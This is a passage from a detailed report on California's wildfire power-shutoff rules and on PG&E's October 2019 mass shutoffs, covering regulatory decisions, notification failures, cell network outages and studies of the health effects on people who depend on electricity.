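- SDG&E must reasonably believe that there is an imminent and significant risk of strong winds toppling its lines onto very dry vegetation.
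- SDG&E must take appropriate and feasible steps to warn and protect the people who lose power.
- The Commission may consider other factors as appropriate.

SDG&E could support its belief about the risk by citing local wind speed, the age and condition of the equipment, the calculated chance of failure, the dryness of the vegetation and any Red Flag Warning. If the Commission found the shutoff reasonable, it could also decide that Tariff Rule 14 protected the company from claims. SDG&E had to notify the Commission's safety staff within 12 hours of cutting power and send them a full report within ten business days after the shutoff ended.

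The statutes had not changed since 2009, but by 2012 the Commission had much more evidence about how lines fail in wind. In 2009 it had declined to count the Guejito and Rice fires of October 2007 in the plan's favour, but in 2012 it cited both, along with the Witch Fire of the same month, as evidence of the danger from failing lines. It still made no finding that SDG&E's equipment had started them.

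The larger change was in what SDG&E had to prove. In 2009 the Commission had required a cost-benefit study of a whole programme of shutoffs. It now explained that this requirement didn't apply when SDG&E used its existing authority, so the company could cut power without ever producing the study. SDG&E would have to defend a shutoff only if the Commission chose to examine it. The new list of factors also left out how many fires candles and generators might start, although the Commission had rejected the 2009 plan partly over that question.

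This was a sensible way to handle a rare emergency, but less suitable for a practice that might recur every autumn, because nobody had to add up the effects of all the shutoffs.

### San Diego's tools and the fires of 2017

Over the next few years SDG&E built a network of weather sensors and cameras, with software to model the wind. It drew up risk profiles for individual canyons and hills and the settlements near them, as CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking* (2018) describes. It also changed its lines so that it could disconnect smaller sections. According to CPUC's *Decision Adopting Deenergization (Public Safety Power Shutoff) Guidelines (Phase 1 Guidelines)* (2019), this steadily reduced the size of the areas it blacked out.

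PG&E and SCE also shut off power lines for safety after 2012, but the notice and reporting duties in the 2012 decision applied only to SDG&E. The Commission did require certain utilities to write fire-prevention plans that addressed gusts exceeding the design standards for their lines, according to CPUC's *Decision Granting in Part and Denying in Part the Petition* (2014).

The 2017 fires gave the other utilities much more reason to consider planned shutoffs. That season was then the most destructive on record in California, with fires in Santa Rosa, Los Angeles and Ventura. The Thomas Fire was then the largest in the state's history. The Commission also refused that year to let SDG&E recover its 2007 fire costs, so other utilities could see that they might have to bear such losses themselves.

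SDG&E shut off power in December 2017, and the Commission's safety staff reviewed the decision the following May. They found that the company had faced a significant risk, had tried other measures first and had made reasonable efforts to limit the harm. The staff, though not the commissioners themselves, therefore concluded that the shutoffs "appear to have been reasonable". It was the only such review the staff had completed by early 2019, according to the Mussey Grade Road Alliance, the local group that had opposed the 2009 plan.

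### Resolution ESRB-8 and Senate Bill 901

On July 12, 2018, the Commission adopted Resolution ESRB-8, which extended the 2012 rules to every investor-owned electric utility in the state. All of them now had ten business days to report on a shutoff, and they also had to file a report if they warned people of a shutoff but then kept the power on. The reports had to list complaints and claims, describe how the company restored power, and explain any failure to give at least two hours' notice.

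Before using shutoffs in a new area, a utility had to meet with the communities there. It had 30 days to send the Commission a plan for outreach and for reducing harm, and 90 days to hold workshops with local, state and tribal representatives, according to the Commission's announcement (YubaNet, 2018). It also had to help critical facilities work out whether they needed backup power, and might have to supply generators to those that were badly prepared.

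The resolution also widened the grounds for a shutoff. The 2012 decision covered the danger that wind would topple a line onto dry vegetation. The CPUC added the danger that wind would cause "major vegetation-related impacts" on the equipment, such as a branch hitting a line that was still standing. The wider grounds match how lines start fires much more closely, but they also make a shutoff easier to justify, because a branch can hit a line even when its poles are strong enough to withstand the wind.

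These requirements governed how a utility should carry out a shutoff, but a utility that hadn't met them still had the authority to cut power. If dangerous weather arrived before the company had held its community meetings, for example, the Commission expected it to use its best judgment and explain the omission in its report.

Senate Bill 901, which the governor signed on September 21, 2018, then required California's electric utilities to prepare wildfire mitigation plans that covered shutoffs. Each plan needed procedures for disabling reclosers and de-energizing parts of the distribution system, and had to consider how these measures would affect public safety, including first responders and health and communication services. It also had to include a procedure for notifying customers that considered the need to give priority to first responders, health care facilities and telephone companies.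 The law did not require utilities to cut power, but it made them plan for shutoffs before the fire season, whereas the 2012 decision had treated shutoffs as an emergency response.

### PG&E's first shutoff and the Camp Fire

PG&E carried out its first shutoff under a wildfire programme on October 14, 2018. It cut power to about 60,000 customers in parts of the Sierra Nevada foothills and the North Bay, north of San Francisco.

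Three weeks later, on November 6, PG&E began warning customers in several northern counties, including parts of Butte County, of another possible shutoff on November 8. It eventually warned about 70,000 customers. Early on November 8 the Camp Fire started in Butte County, and it destroyed most of the town of Paradise within hours. That afternoon PG&E announced that it would not cut the power, because the weather had not met its criteria. The fire killed 85 people, more than any other in California's history.

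PG&E almost certainly could not have prevented the disaster by carrying out its planned shutoff. The fire began at a tower on the Caribou-Palermo line, a 115,000-volt transmission line, after a worn metal hook broke. PG&E's 2018 programme covered distribution lines and transmission lines of up to 70,000 volts, so the planned shutoff would have blacked out homes in the area but left the Caribou-Palermo line running.

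In May 2019 Cal FIRE reported a second ignition, which it attributed to vegetation touching a PG&E distribution line, the kind of line the programme did cover. But the first fire overran the second, so preventing the second would probably not have saved Paradise.

The failure therefore lay more in the programme's scope than in the decision to cancel. PG&E extended the programme to higher-voltage lines in 2019. Tellus Venture's *Electric utilities will decide when to cut power*, a blog post on the Commission's draft rules that year, cited the Camp Fire to argue that utilities should stay free to shut down transmission lines as they saw fit. It also noted that a single transmission shutoff might affect hundreds of thousands of people or more.

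The CPUC had little experience with transmission shutoffs, because nearly all shutoffs until then had involved distribution lines. In its 2019 decision, it let the utilities decide whether to shut off transmission lines, gave them three months to produce interim procedures for doing so, and told them to warn CAISO, the grid operator, as far ahead as possible. It put off most other questions about transmission shutoffs.

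### The notice timetable of May 2019

The CPUC opened a new proceeding on shutoffs in December 2018, after receiving what it called a large volume of input from the public, government agencies and first responders concerned about the practice. The first result was Decision 19-05-042, adopted on May 30, 2019, which dealt mainly with whom utilities should notify of a shutoff and when.

| When | Whom the utility tells | How firm the duty is |
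|---|---|---|
| It opens its emergency centre for a possible shutoff or finds one likely, whichever is first | Public safety partners | Must |
| 48 to 72 hours before | Public safety partners and neighbouring jurisdictions that may lose power | Should, whenever possible |
| 24 to 48 hours before | All other affected customers and people | Should, whenever possible |
| It decides to cut the power | Not specified | Must |
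| 1 to 4 hours before | Everyone affected | Should, if possible |
| The power goes off | Everyone affected | Must |
| Power is about to return | Everyone affected | Must |
| Power is fully back | Everyone affected | Must |

The last three duties are less clear than they appear in the table, because the Commission wrote that utilities "must" give these notices but also included them in a timetable that utilities "should, whenever possible" follow. The Commission acknowledged that a shutoff might disable the telephones and internet connections people needed to receive the notices. It required utilities to prepare a strategy for reaching people after the power went off, but didn't prescribe one.

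The minimum notice times were a compromise. Everyone wanted as much warning as possible, but the Commission worried that very early warnings would confuse people or lead them to ignore later ones, especially if the utility then kept the power on. A utility that missed the minimum times had to explain why in its post-event report.

Many parties wanted critical facilities and people with access and functional needs to receive priority notice too. The Commission refused to require this because it wanted emergency responders to have time to prepare. Hospital emergency departments counted as emergency responders, so they received priority notice. Nursing homes and dialysis centres were critical facilities but not public safety partners, so utilities could notify them with the general public. The order of notice was a minimum requirement, and utilities could warn more people early.

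The first notice to public safety partners had to give the expected start of the shutoff, its likely length and the time needed to restore power. Some utilities objected to estimating the length, but the Commission required it because they already had weather forecasts. It allowed them to give the public a range, such as two to seven days. Utilities also had to send partners a digital map of the shutoff area's boundaries. SCE suggested that agencies download the map from a public website, but the Commission rejected this because the extra steps would take time and could introduce errors.

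Notices to the public had to include who was sending the warning, what the threat was, whether it affected the recipient's location, what to do and how long the outage would last. Utilities were to use several channels, including telephone calls, texts, emails, social media and agencies that serve disadvantaged communities, and to allow for rural areas without broadband. They had to send the notices in English, Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog and Vietnamese, and in Korean and Russian where those languages were common.

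Utilities had to develop ways to notify people with access and functional needs, "up to and including in-person notification", but the Commission did not list anyone whom a utility had to visit. It said that utilities should strive for positive notification, which means confirming that a person has received the message, and that this effort should include medical baseline customers who depend on electricity to stay alive.

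At least two months before each fire season, utilities had to update their lists of emergency contacts, which had to include someone available at any hour and at least one substitute. They also had to practise using the lists. But the 2019 season was very close, and the Commission conceded that some of the new rules would take longer to put in place. It told the utilities to make "every effort" and to report on their progress after three months and again after nine.

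### What "last resort" requires

The 2012 decision had directed SDG&E to shut off power only as a last resort. Decision 19-05-042 made this a binding rule for all the utilities. A company must be able to justify cutting power instead of using other measures, and it may never cut power solely to reduce its own liability. A shutoff may still have that effect, since almost any shutoff that reduces the risk of fire also reduces the company's liability.

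The Commission never settled which other measures a utility must try first. In one finding, it said a utility can shut off power after it has "exhausted all other means" of preventing its equipment from starting a fire. Read literally, this would rule out nearly every shutoff, since a utility can always bury another mile of line or cut down more trees. On a narrower reading, the utility must exhaust only the measures it can still take once dangerous weather is forecast, such as changing relay settings or sending crews to watch the lines. The Commission seems to have meant something closer to the narrower reading, because it separately told utilities to keep strengthening their systems so that they would need fewer and smaller shutoffs.

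In practice, a utility had to justify a shutoff in its post-event report. It had to set out the alternatives and weigh the benefit of the shutoff against the risk. It also had to describe what it had already done to reduce fire risk in the area and how far it had divided circuits to black out fewer people.

PG&E had asked the Commission to let utilities wait before having to weigh the benefits of a shutoff against its risks. The Commission required the weighing immediately but prescribed no method, so a utility could comply with a paragraph of general reasoning. The Utility Reform Network and the Center for Accessible Technology, which represent consumers and people with disabilities, had proposed that utilities report every known case of harm from a shutoff. The Commission did not include this requirement, which made the weighing harder to check, because a report could describe the wind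 in detail and contain very little about what had happened to people without power.

Public safety partners, critical facilities and residents had 15 days to comment on each report, and the safety staff would then review it. The staff still had no detailed standard for deciding whether a shutoff had been a last resort. The Commission planned to consider such a standard in the next phase of the proceeding, along with whether utilities were using shutoffs only as a last resort. Until then, the last-resort rule in practice mainly required utilities to explain a shutoff after it had happened.

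## The mass shutoffs of October 2019 and the public reaction

Four months after the Commission adopted its notice timetable, PG&E began the largest shutoffs in the state up to that point. It cut power to about 735,000 customers starting October 9, 2019, about 179,000 starting October 23, and about 968,000 in the last week of the month. Its website crashed during the first shutoff, and about 50,000 customers lost power without warning across all three.

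### From October 9 to November 20

On October 4, while PG&E was preparing a smaller shutoff, its meteorologists saw a stronger windstorm coming the following week. In its report on the October 9 shutoff, PG&E (2019) explains that its software compared the forecast with weather records going back to 1995. The closest match was October 8 and 9, 2017, when several catastrophic fires burned in PG&E's territory. On October 6 the company shared its analysis with National Weather Service offices and the region's fire-weather forecasters and invited them to challenge it. They agreed that this looked like the most dangerous wind of the season.

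PG&E shut off the first lines at 12:09 a.m. on October 9, in the north of the state. It cut power to more areas that afternoon and evening, including parts of the San Francisco Bay Area, and to Kern County the next morning. In all, customers in 35 counties lost power. The wind reached the East Bay and Santa Cruz later than expected, so PG&E postponed the cut there from 5 p.m. to 10 p.m.

Once the wind eased, about 6,000 workers and 44 helicopters inspected more than 25,000 miles of line. By 10:30 p.m. on October 11, 98 percent of customers had power again, according to a company statement in Oil & Gas 360's *Essentially All Customers Restored in 18 Out of 35 Counties*. The last customers got power back at 5:41 p.m. on October 12, almost 90 hours after the first shutoff.

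PG&E shut off power again from October 23 to 25, in four stages across four areas. The Kincade Fire started on the first evening.

The longest outages began at 4 p.m. on October 26. According to PG&E's report on that shutoff (2019), two windstorms came so close together that crews had only about 12 hours of daylight between them for inspections and repairs. Some customers got their power back briefly and lost it again on October 29, while others had no power throughout. The average outage lasted about 55 hours. PG&E restored the last circuit on November 1, six days after the first cut.

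The autumn's last shutoff came on November 20 and 21. News reports on the first day said PG&E was cutting power to about 450,000 people, which was not a final count. CPUC's *Technosylva Reports on 2019 PSPS Events, issued July 9, 2021* (2021) lists this shutoff among PG&E's "small" ones of the year, along with the one on October 23.

The southern utilities cut off far fewer customers. *A (Dangerous) New Normal* (Murillo 2021) gives totals of more than 180,000 for SCE and nearly 30,000 for SDG&E. SCE's shutoffs came in a nearly unbroken series from October 2 to November 4.

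### How many lost power

News reports on October 9 said that the shutoff would affect about 800,000 customers. PG&E estimated 752,000 when it decided to cut the power, but that figure included inactive accounts. The company announced 738,000 during the outage, reported 729,000 to the Commission two weeks later, and then corrected this to 735,400. For the shutoff that began on October 26, it first reported 941,000 and later 967,700. The table uses the corrected figures, which PG&E gave in the case that led to CPUC's *Presiding Officer’s Decision on Alleged Violations of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2021).

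| PG&E shutoff | Customers who lost power | People, at 2.5 per customer | Customers not warned | Medical baseline customers not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 9–12 | 735,400 | 1.84 million | 22,000 | 600 |
| October 23–25 | 178,800 | 0.45 million | 2,100 | 20 |
| October 26–November 1 | 967,700 | 2.42 million | 25,900 | 500 |

The multiplier of 2.5 comes from Cal OES's *October 2019 PSPS Events* (2019), a map on a state Senate committee's website. It is crude because it treats a shop or a set of traffic lights like a household. News reports in late October gave a figure of about three million people. That would require either roughly three people for each PG&E customer or a count that included the other utilities.

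The rows add up to about 1.9 million, close to the "nearly two million customers" that Murillo gives for PG&E, but the number of different customers who lost power is lower because many lost it more than once. State consumer advocates found two hospitals that lost power in all three shutoffs.

### The website, the maps and the telephones

PG&E told customers in its warnings to check its website for details. Traffic then rose from about 7,000 requests an hour to more than 1.7 million, and the site crashed several times. It was down or barely working for most of the October 9 shutoff. PG&E had doubled the capacity of the site's database on October 7, but it had not tested the servers that held the site's fixed content. The company set up a substitute site with the state's technology department, but it did not open until the evening of October 9, after many people had lost power.

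The crash also disabled the address lookup tool. Cities and counties needed it because PG&E had deliberately drawn a margin around each outage area on its maps, which exaggerated the area's extent by as much as 20 percent. Cal OES had helped choose this method, but the Commission's rules required the most accurate boundaries possible. Local officials couldn't tell whether a water pump or police station near the edge of an area would lose power, and some prepared buildings that were never going to lose it.

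PG&E also gave local governments a private data portal, but some found the wrong files in it. According to the CPUC decision, San José received data for Bakersfield, more than 200 miles away, and didn't get its own until the second day. Marin County received files for San Luis Obispo and Kern counties. PG&E argued that the portal had never gone down, but the Commission answered that a portal without the right information was in effect inaccessible.

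In its October 25 report, PG&E admitted that calls had overloaded its call centres on October 7 and 8, when it sent the first warnings, and that customers had waited too long. These delays came when people most needed to know whether to prepare. In 2021 the Commission found that the centres had had enough staff, but it was judging October 9 to 12, when the average wait was ten seconds or less, so the two accounts can both be true.

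Some of these problems were easy to fix. PG&E moved the most heavily used parts of its website to servers that could handle more traffic. In late October the site stayed up on a day with about 25 percent more visitors than the busiest day of the first shutoff.

### Why 50,000 customers had no warning

To warn people, PG&E had to turn a weather map into a list of power lines, and then into a list of customers. Staff did part of this by hand. The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, said PG&E conceded that it hadn't tested the method beforehand. A mistake at either step could leave a whole neighbourhood without a warning.

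PG&E's list of customers to warn could also be wrong. Utilities sometimes supply customers temporarily from a different circuit, for example during repairs. PG&E sent warnings based on customers' normal circuits, so it missed those whose temporary circuit was about to be shut off. In other cases, its records didn't connect a customer to the right transformer.

PG&E knew in September that it had no contact details for up to 5 percent of customers, but it sent staff only to the homes of medical baseline customers. It repeated automated calls and texts to these customers every hour until someone responded, and visited the homes where no one did. It made 5,080 visits in the first shutoff. If nobody answered, the visitor left a notice on the door, which PG&E counted as a successful contact.

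The total of 50,000 is probably too low. PG&E's report on the October 26 shutoff left out about 13,000 customers who lost power without warning for five hours or less. About 400 of them were medical baseline customers. Adding those 400 to the 1,120 in the table gives roughly 1,500, close to the figure the Commission's own Public Advocates Office used. The total also leaves out every customer PG&E recorded as notified, however brief the message. A group of large industrial customers disputed one such record, which was for a 12-second telephone call.

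PG&E pointed out that it had warned about 97 percent of affected customers, and that the rules required notice only "whenever possible". The Commission replied that 50,000 customers without warning was still a large number, and that PG&E hadn't shown it was impossible to reach the medical baseline customers. It blamed many of the failures on poor preparation. The share of customers who got no warning fell from 3.0 percent in the first shutoff to 1.2 percent in the second, but rose to 2.7 percent in the third, so the company hadn't solved the problem for a very large shutoff.

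Other warnings came late. PG&E told state agencies on October 6 that a shutoff was possible, but it didn't start notifying local public safety partners until the afternoon of October 7, at most 36 hours before it shut off the first lines. The Commission's timetable called for at least 48 hours' notice. On the morning of October 8 the company enlarged the shutoff area, and some customers learned only then that they would lose power that night. PG&E also generally avoided automated calls between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m., in line with a federal telemarketing rule that didn't apply to safety warnings.

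Some people were warned of outages that never came. Counties sent messages to all their residents when PG&E planned to cut power to only some of them. PG&E also cancelled parts of its shutoffs when the forecast improved, which spared about 92,000 customers at the end of October. Those cancellations were good decisions, but they made the warnings less reliable.

### Coordination with cities and counties

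San José had employees ready to visit medical baseline customers whom PG&E couldn't reach. But the company insisted on sending the names through Santa Clara County, and the city received them only 30 minutes before the shutoff. PG&E's regular briefing call for local agencies grew from 200 participants to 1,000, so the company had to change the call's format during the emergency.

The Associated Press later found that only a handful of PG&E's emergency staff had been trained in the system California agencies use to manage disasters together, CBS News reported. This may help explain why PG&E had trouble working with the counties. After the first shutoff, PG&E promised to train its emergency teams in the system and gave each county a single contact person.

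PG&E also had to improvise where the outage threatened public infrastructure. It supplied generators to the Caldecott Tunnel, a major road tunnel east of Oakland, to water pumping stations, and to parts of the Bay Area's rail system. The company acknowledged that it should have identified these sites before the shutoff.

PG&E opened 33 centres where residents could charge phones and small medical devices. About 5,300 people visited them, a tiny fraction of those without power. All but three of the centres were tents or trailers, and most closed at 6 p.m. The company accepted that it had chosen the locations without working closely enough with counties and tribes.

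### The Kincade Fire

At about 9:25 p.m. on October 23, a fire started in the hills northeast of Geyserville, in Sonoma County. PG&E had already switched off nearby distribution lines, but a 230,000-volt transmission line was still on and failed near where the fire began. The Kincade Fire burned nearly 78,000 acres, destroyed 374 buildings and forced more than 180,000 people to leave their homes, according to Murillo. In July 2020, Cal Fire concluded that PG&E's transmission lines had caused the fire.

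PG&E assessed transmission lines separately from distribution lines. It looked at the forecast wind along each line, the type of tower, past outages and recent inspection results. On this basis, it decided before the October 9 shutoff to leave most of the transmission lines in the area on, because it judged them in good condition and unlikely to start a fire.

The transmission line that failed near Geyserville was covered by PG&E's shutoff programme, unlike the line that started the Camp Fire. PG&E had to choose which transmission lines to switch off, and it left this one on. People in the area therefore had an outage and a major fire on the same night.

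Shutting off every transmission line in windy areas would have left many more customers without power. One line near Santa Rosa ran partly through a dangerous area, and shutting down the whole line would have cut off about 20,000 customers elsewhere. In the October 26 shutoff, PG&E found a way to isolate the dangerous section. On the Central Coast, it kept power on for about 40,000 customers by supplying their substation from other lines. Partial shutoffs can spare many people, but as the Kincade Fire showed, the utility must judge correctly which lines are safe to leave on.

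The shutoff that began on October 26 overlapped with the evacuation. Many people left their homes in the dark, as opponents of SDG&E's plan had feared in 2009.

### The political reaction

By October 10, Governor Newsom had blamed the shutoffs on PG&E's "greed and mismanagement." Vandals threw eggs at one of the company's offices, and someone shot at a PG&E vehicle.

Newsom demanded that PG&E credit $100 to each affected household and $250 to each small business. The company agreed by the end of October and eventually credited $86 million, according to a CPUC announcement. At those rates, the 636,000 residential and 81,000 commercial and industrial customers in PG&E's first count for October 9 would have received about $84 million, so the credits seem to have covered only that shutoff, although more customers lost power later in the month.

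On October 18 the Commission summoned PG&E's executives to an emergency meeting, where they admitted serious failures. The company also said shutoffs might not become much less common for ten years, which angered state officials. Two months later its chief executive, Bill Johnson, told a US Senate committee that PG&E would probably need five years to "largely eliminate this tool".

The Commission announced an investigation on October 28, the day the Los Angeles Times published *PG&E failed to notify 23,000 of blackouts* (2019). On November 12 it ordered PG&E to explain why the company shouldn't be sanctioned, and the case ended in a fine. On November 13 the commissioners voted unanimously to examine the October shutoffs by all three large utilities, as SDG&E noted in a statement promising to cooperate. State senators held a hearing on November 18.

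PG&E was already bankrupt, so its critics also debated who should own it. In late October Newsom said he would welcome a bid from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. On November 1 he warned that the state would prepare to take over if PG&E couldn't settle its bankruptcy. San José's mayor, Sam Liccardo, proposed turning the company into a customer-owned cooperative, and more than 20 other local leaders supported him. In February 2020 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill for a public takeover. A new owner might have spent more on maintenance, but it would probably still have needed shutoffs while it repaired the same lines.

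### PG&E's case for cutting the power

PG&E accepted much of the criticism of how it had carried out the first shutoff. In its October 25 report, it called the shutoff's scale "unsustainable in the long term" but insisted that cutting the power had been right. The forecasters agreed about the danger, and the weather resembled conditions on the night of the 2017 fires. The Camp Fire had killed 85 people less than a year before. After the shutoff, crews found damage on the lines that might have started fires.

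PG&E argued that an unpopular outage is better than another deadly fire. Most households can recover from two days without power, but nobody can undo a fire like the one in Paradise. The company also had to decide before it knew where a line would break, so it inevitably cut off many people whose lines would have been fine. The argument is strong, though weaker for people who need electricity to stay alive.

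PG&E's task had become harder since 2012, when official maps put 15 percent of its territory at elevated risk of wildfire. By 2019 the figure was about half, according to a company fact sheet in T&D World (2019), though some of that increase may reflect changes in the maps. The company tried to limit the outages by switching off only parts of circuits, which it estimated had spared about 77,000 customers in the first shutoff and 533,000 in the one that began on October 26.

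The wind measurements support the decision better in some places than in others. On October 10, a station in Sonoma County recorded a gust of 77 mph, and one in Contra Costa County recorded 75 mph. But in 13 of the 35 counties where PG&E cut power, the highest gust it listed was below 40 mph, and in Alpine County it was only 20 mph. Those cuts may still have been justified, because a weather station can miss the wind on a nearby ridge, and some towns lost power because the lines supplying them crossed dangerous areas elsewhere. Still, the low readings suggest that a more precise shutoff could have been smaller. PG&E admitted that some customers in Humboldt County lost power unnecessarily, because lines that could have supplied them were out of service.

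### What people objected to

Local governments mostly complained about how PG&E ran the shutoffs. Carmel Angelo, the chief executive of Mendocino County, said in late October that the issue was "the lack of communication," not the shutoffs themselves. San José and a group of nine other local governments made similar complaints to the Commission about the website, maps and missing data. RCRC, an association of rural counties, stressed that an April 2020 report by the Commission's staff had found poor coordination by all three large utilities.

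By October 22, PG&E knew of only seven formal complaints to the Commission about the first shutoff. Two people said they had received no warning, one said the website didn't work, and a medical baseline customer wanted fewer calls. The others asked about generators, a credit, or why the power was off and when it would return. PG&E had also received 450 claims for losses, more than half of them for spoiled food, but the customers who filed them did not necessarily think the shutoff was unjustified.

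Newsom blamed PG&E for neglecting its system until it needed such large shutoffs, a charge that would stand even if every customer had received a warning. Murillo builds on this to argue against the utilities' broad authority to shut off power, because a company that can respond to wind by turning off the power has less reason to pay for expensive repairs. He wants the Commission to examine what a utility has spent on its lines before accepting a shutoff as reasonable, but he doesn't propose banning shutoffs.

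The official record contains many more objections to how PG&E carried out the shutoffs than to shutting off power at all. But the Commission's case against PG&E covered only how the company carried them out, so the parties had little reason to argue about anything else. The staff report also didn't judge whether the utilities should have cut the power. The record is therefore good evidence of what local officials wanted PG&E to fix, but much weaker evidence of how many Californians would have accepted a well-run shutoff of the same size.

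## Harm to people who depend on electricity for their health

PG&E's argument that an outage does less lasting harm than a deadly fire is weakest for people who need electricity to breathe, move around or keep their medicine cold. Two 2026 studies of hospital records found more visits for breathing problems during large shutoffs. Neither counted people who died at home, so the number of deaths, if any, is unknown.

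### What stops working

An oxygen concentrator extracts oxygen from the air for people whose lungs work poorly. Its battery often lasts only three to four hours, according to *Co-exposure to planned power outages and wildfire PM2.5 and acute healthcare utilization* (Wilner, Jones-Ngo and colleagues, 2026). Backup batteries for home medical equipment generally last less than 12 hours, while the median shutoff in the paper's data lasted 86. Someone who stays at home therefore needs another source of power within the first day, and advance notice helps only if it gives them time to find one.

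Ventilators and nebulisers, which turn liquid medicine into a mist, have the same problem. Human Rights Watch's *US power outages endanger people with disabilities* (2019) adds powered wheelchairs, lifts and refrigerated medicine to the list. Such equipment lets many disabled and older people live at home instead of in a nursing home. A wheelchair user on an upper floor may be unable to leave the building once the lift stops, even if a charging centre is nearby.

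Outages can also harm people who own no medical equipment. Santa Ana winds sometimes bring heatwaves outside the summer, and people without power can't run air conditioning, as Benmarhnia, Errett and Casey (2025) point out in *Beneath the smoke*. They can't run air filters either, so they breathe more smoke if there is a fire. According to CalMatters' *Turning off power to combat wildfires could harm the very people*, most outage-related deaths after Hurricane Irma in 2017 were heat deaths among older adults, and far fewer were among people on ventilators or dialysis. Heat could be a danger in California too, because most of the shutoffs Wilner and colleagues studied came in summer and autumn.

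Medical care also becomes harder to get. The aid organisation Direct Relief surveyed California's community health centres in October 2019 and found that only 44 percent had a backup source of power. Some of those with generators had to choose which systems to keep on. Patients missed thousands of medical visits because of the outages (Direct Relief, *California power outage toll includes thousands of missed medical visits*, 2019). Hospitals have generators but can run short of diesel in a long outage.

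### Why mobile phones failed

During the October 2017 wildfires, about 80 percent of 911 calls came from mobile phones, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting Wireless Provider Resiliency Strategies* (2020). Mobile networks need electricity to run their cell sites, the masts and other structures that carry their antennas.

Federal Communications Commission (2019) data show that 0.3 percent of cell sites in the affected counties were out of service because of the shutoffs on the morning of October 26, 2019, before PG&E's largest shutoff began. The figure rose to 3.3 percent on October 28 and was down to 0.4 percent on November 1. These percentages look small because they average over a very large area. Marin County, north of San Francisco, lost 57 percent of its 280 cell sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California suffered widespread cellphone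 outages during fires* (2019). Techwire's *PG&E outages impact Bay Area cell service during fires* reports 118 sites out in Sonoma County, where the Kincade Fire was burning, 108 in Contra Costa and 96 in San Mateo.

Landline and cable services failed too. At the peak, companies reported that 455,000 subscribers in 32 counties had no service. In *Large scale telco, cable and mobile service outages follow California power cuts*, Blum (2019) suggests this count may be too low. Companies report to the federal system voluntarily, and their figures may leave out homes where the network still worked but the modem had no power.

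Of the 160 cell sites down in Marin, 134 were undamaged but had lost power. ABC7 News' *Cell phone outages caused by power blackout spark safety concerns* (2019) reported that some sites had no generator and others had batteries that lasted as little as four hours.

Older telephones worked in a blackout because the phone company's exchange powered the handset. Regulators knew that mobile networks were different. After Hurricane Katrina, the Federal Communications Commission adopted a rule in 2007 that required eight hours of backup power at cell sites. The California commission decided in September 2008 to rely on that rule instead of writing its own. Two months later the White House budget office objected to how the federal agency had adopted the rule. By 2019 neither regulator required any backup power at cell sites, according to KQED's *Here's Why You Lost Cell Service During PG&E Power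 Shutoffs*. That August a California commissioner asked the phone companies how they had prepared, and they generally said they were ready.

Verizon (2019) told the Commission that only 8 percent of its Marin sites were out on October 28, and credited its backup power and network design. Verizon had an obvious interest in comparing well with its competitors, but if its figure is right, they could have avoided most of their failures.

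In July 2020 the California Public Utilities Commission gave wireless companies 12 months to install 72 hours of backup power (*CPUC Requires Wireless Companies to Better Serve Customers in Emergencies*, 2020). RCRC, the rural counties' association, reported that the Commission later set the same 72-hour requirement for landline providers. Seventy-two hours would have covered the average outage of about 55 hours in PG&E's largest shutoff, but not the longest outages. The rule applies only in districts the state classes as having a high fire threat. Towns outside those districts can lose power too, and their cell sites may have no more backup than they had in 2019.

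### A study of 6.7 million hospital visits

Wilner and colleagues examined emergency-department visits and unplanned hospital admissions among Californians aged 20 and over from 2013 to 2019. Their records included about 6.7 million visits for respiratory illness of all kinds and 516,000 for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease that makes it hard to breathe out. They also included 2.9 million visits for heart and circulatory disease and 1.9 million for psychiatric illness.

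They used a case-crossover design, which compares each patient with the same patient on other days. Suppose a woman went to hospital on Wednesday, October 9, 2019. The researchers would check whether her zip code had a shutoff that day and on the other Wednesdays in October. If shutoffs had no effect on health, they should be about as common on the comparison days as on the days when people went to hospital. Her age, income and smoking habits can't explain a difference, because they hardly change within a month.

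The researchers called a shutoff severe if more than 593 customers in a zip code lost power. On days with a severe shutoff and no wildfire smoke, the odds ratio for a respiratory visit was 1.06 (95 percent confidence interval 1.02 to 1.11). Any one person is unlikely to go to hospital on a given day, so this means roughly 6 percent more visits than usual. For COPD the odds ratio was 1.29 (1.15 to 1.44), and the association was stronger among people aged 65 and over. Heart and psychiatric visits did not rise.

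Smoke made the respiratory effect larger. Without a shutoff, an extra 10 micrograms of fine smoke particles per cubic metre had an odds ratio of 1.01. If the two hazards acted independently, a severe shutoff with that much smoke should have had an odds ratio of about 1.07 (1.06 × 1.01), but the researchers found 1.16 (1.10 to 1.22). One plausible reason is that people without power can't filter their air. For COPD, the odds ratio for the two hazards combined was 1.37 (1.19 to 1.58).

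Some smoke was present about two-thirds of the times a zip code had a shutoff. But smoke averaged only 3.3 micrograms on hospital-visit days with a severe shutoff, about a third of the amount the 1.16 figure is based on, so the combined effect was usually smaller.

The paper is inconsistent about how long the respiratory effect lasts. The researchers repeated the analysis using average exposure over the day of the visit and the three days before it. The abstract calls the results similar to the same-day results, but the results section, which is probably more reliable, reports no rise in respiratory visits after shutoffs alone. COPD visits rose over the longer window, but by less than in the same-day analysis, with an odds ratio of 1.14.

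### How many extra visits?

The odds ratios also allow a rough estimate of how many visits the shutoffs caused. If COPD visits run at 1.29 times their normal rate, then 0.29 out of every 1.29 visits, or about 22 percent, wouldn't have happened without the shutoff. Wilner and colleagues recorded 965 COPD visits on days with a shutoff of any size. If all 965 had happened during severe shutoffs, about 217 would be attributable to them, with a confidence interval of 126 to 295.

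The true figure for severe shutoffs is probably lower, because some of the 965 visits happened during smaller shutoffs. Adjusting for smoke would raise it slightly. The same method attributes at most about 466 of the 8,237 exposed respiratory visits to shutoffs, with a range of about 160 to 820. The respiratory figure should include the COPD visits, so the two can't be added.

A few hundred hospital visits over seven years is a small number compared with the millions of people who lost power. But the count, which ends in 2019, leaves out everyone under 20, anyone who became ill and stayed at home, and anyone who died without reaching a hospital.

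The odds ratios probably understate the risk to someone who actually lost power. The study assigned exposure by zip code, so many of the patients it counted as exposed still had electricity. If a third of a zip code lost power and all the extra COPD visits came from that third, a 29 percent rise overall would mean an 87 percent rise among the people who lost power, with the same total number of extra visits.

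The same problem makes it hard to interpret the results for smaller shutoffs. The researchers found no rise in visits when 593 or fewer customers in a zip code lost power. They suggest that a large outage does more damage because it also closes pharmacies and other services people share. That may be true, but in a small outage nearly all the patients in the zip code still have power, so the study could easily miss a serious effect on the few who don't.

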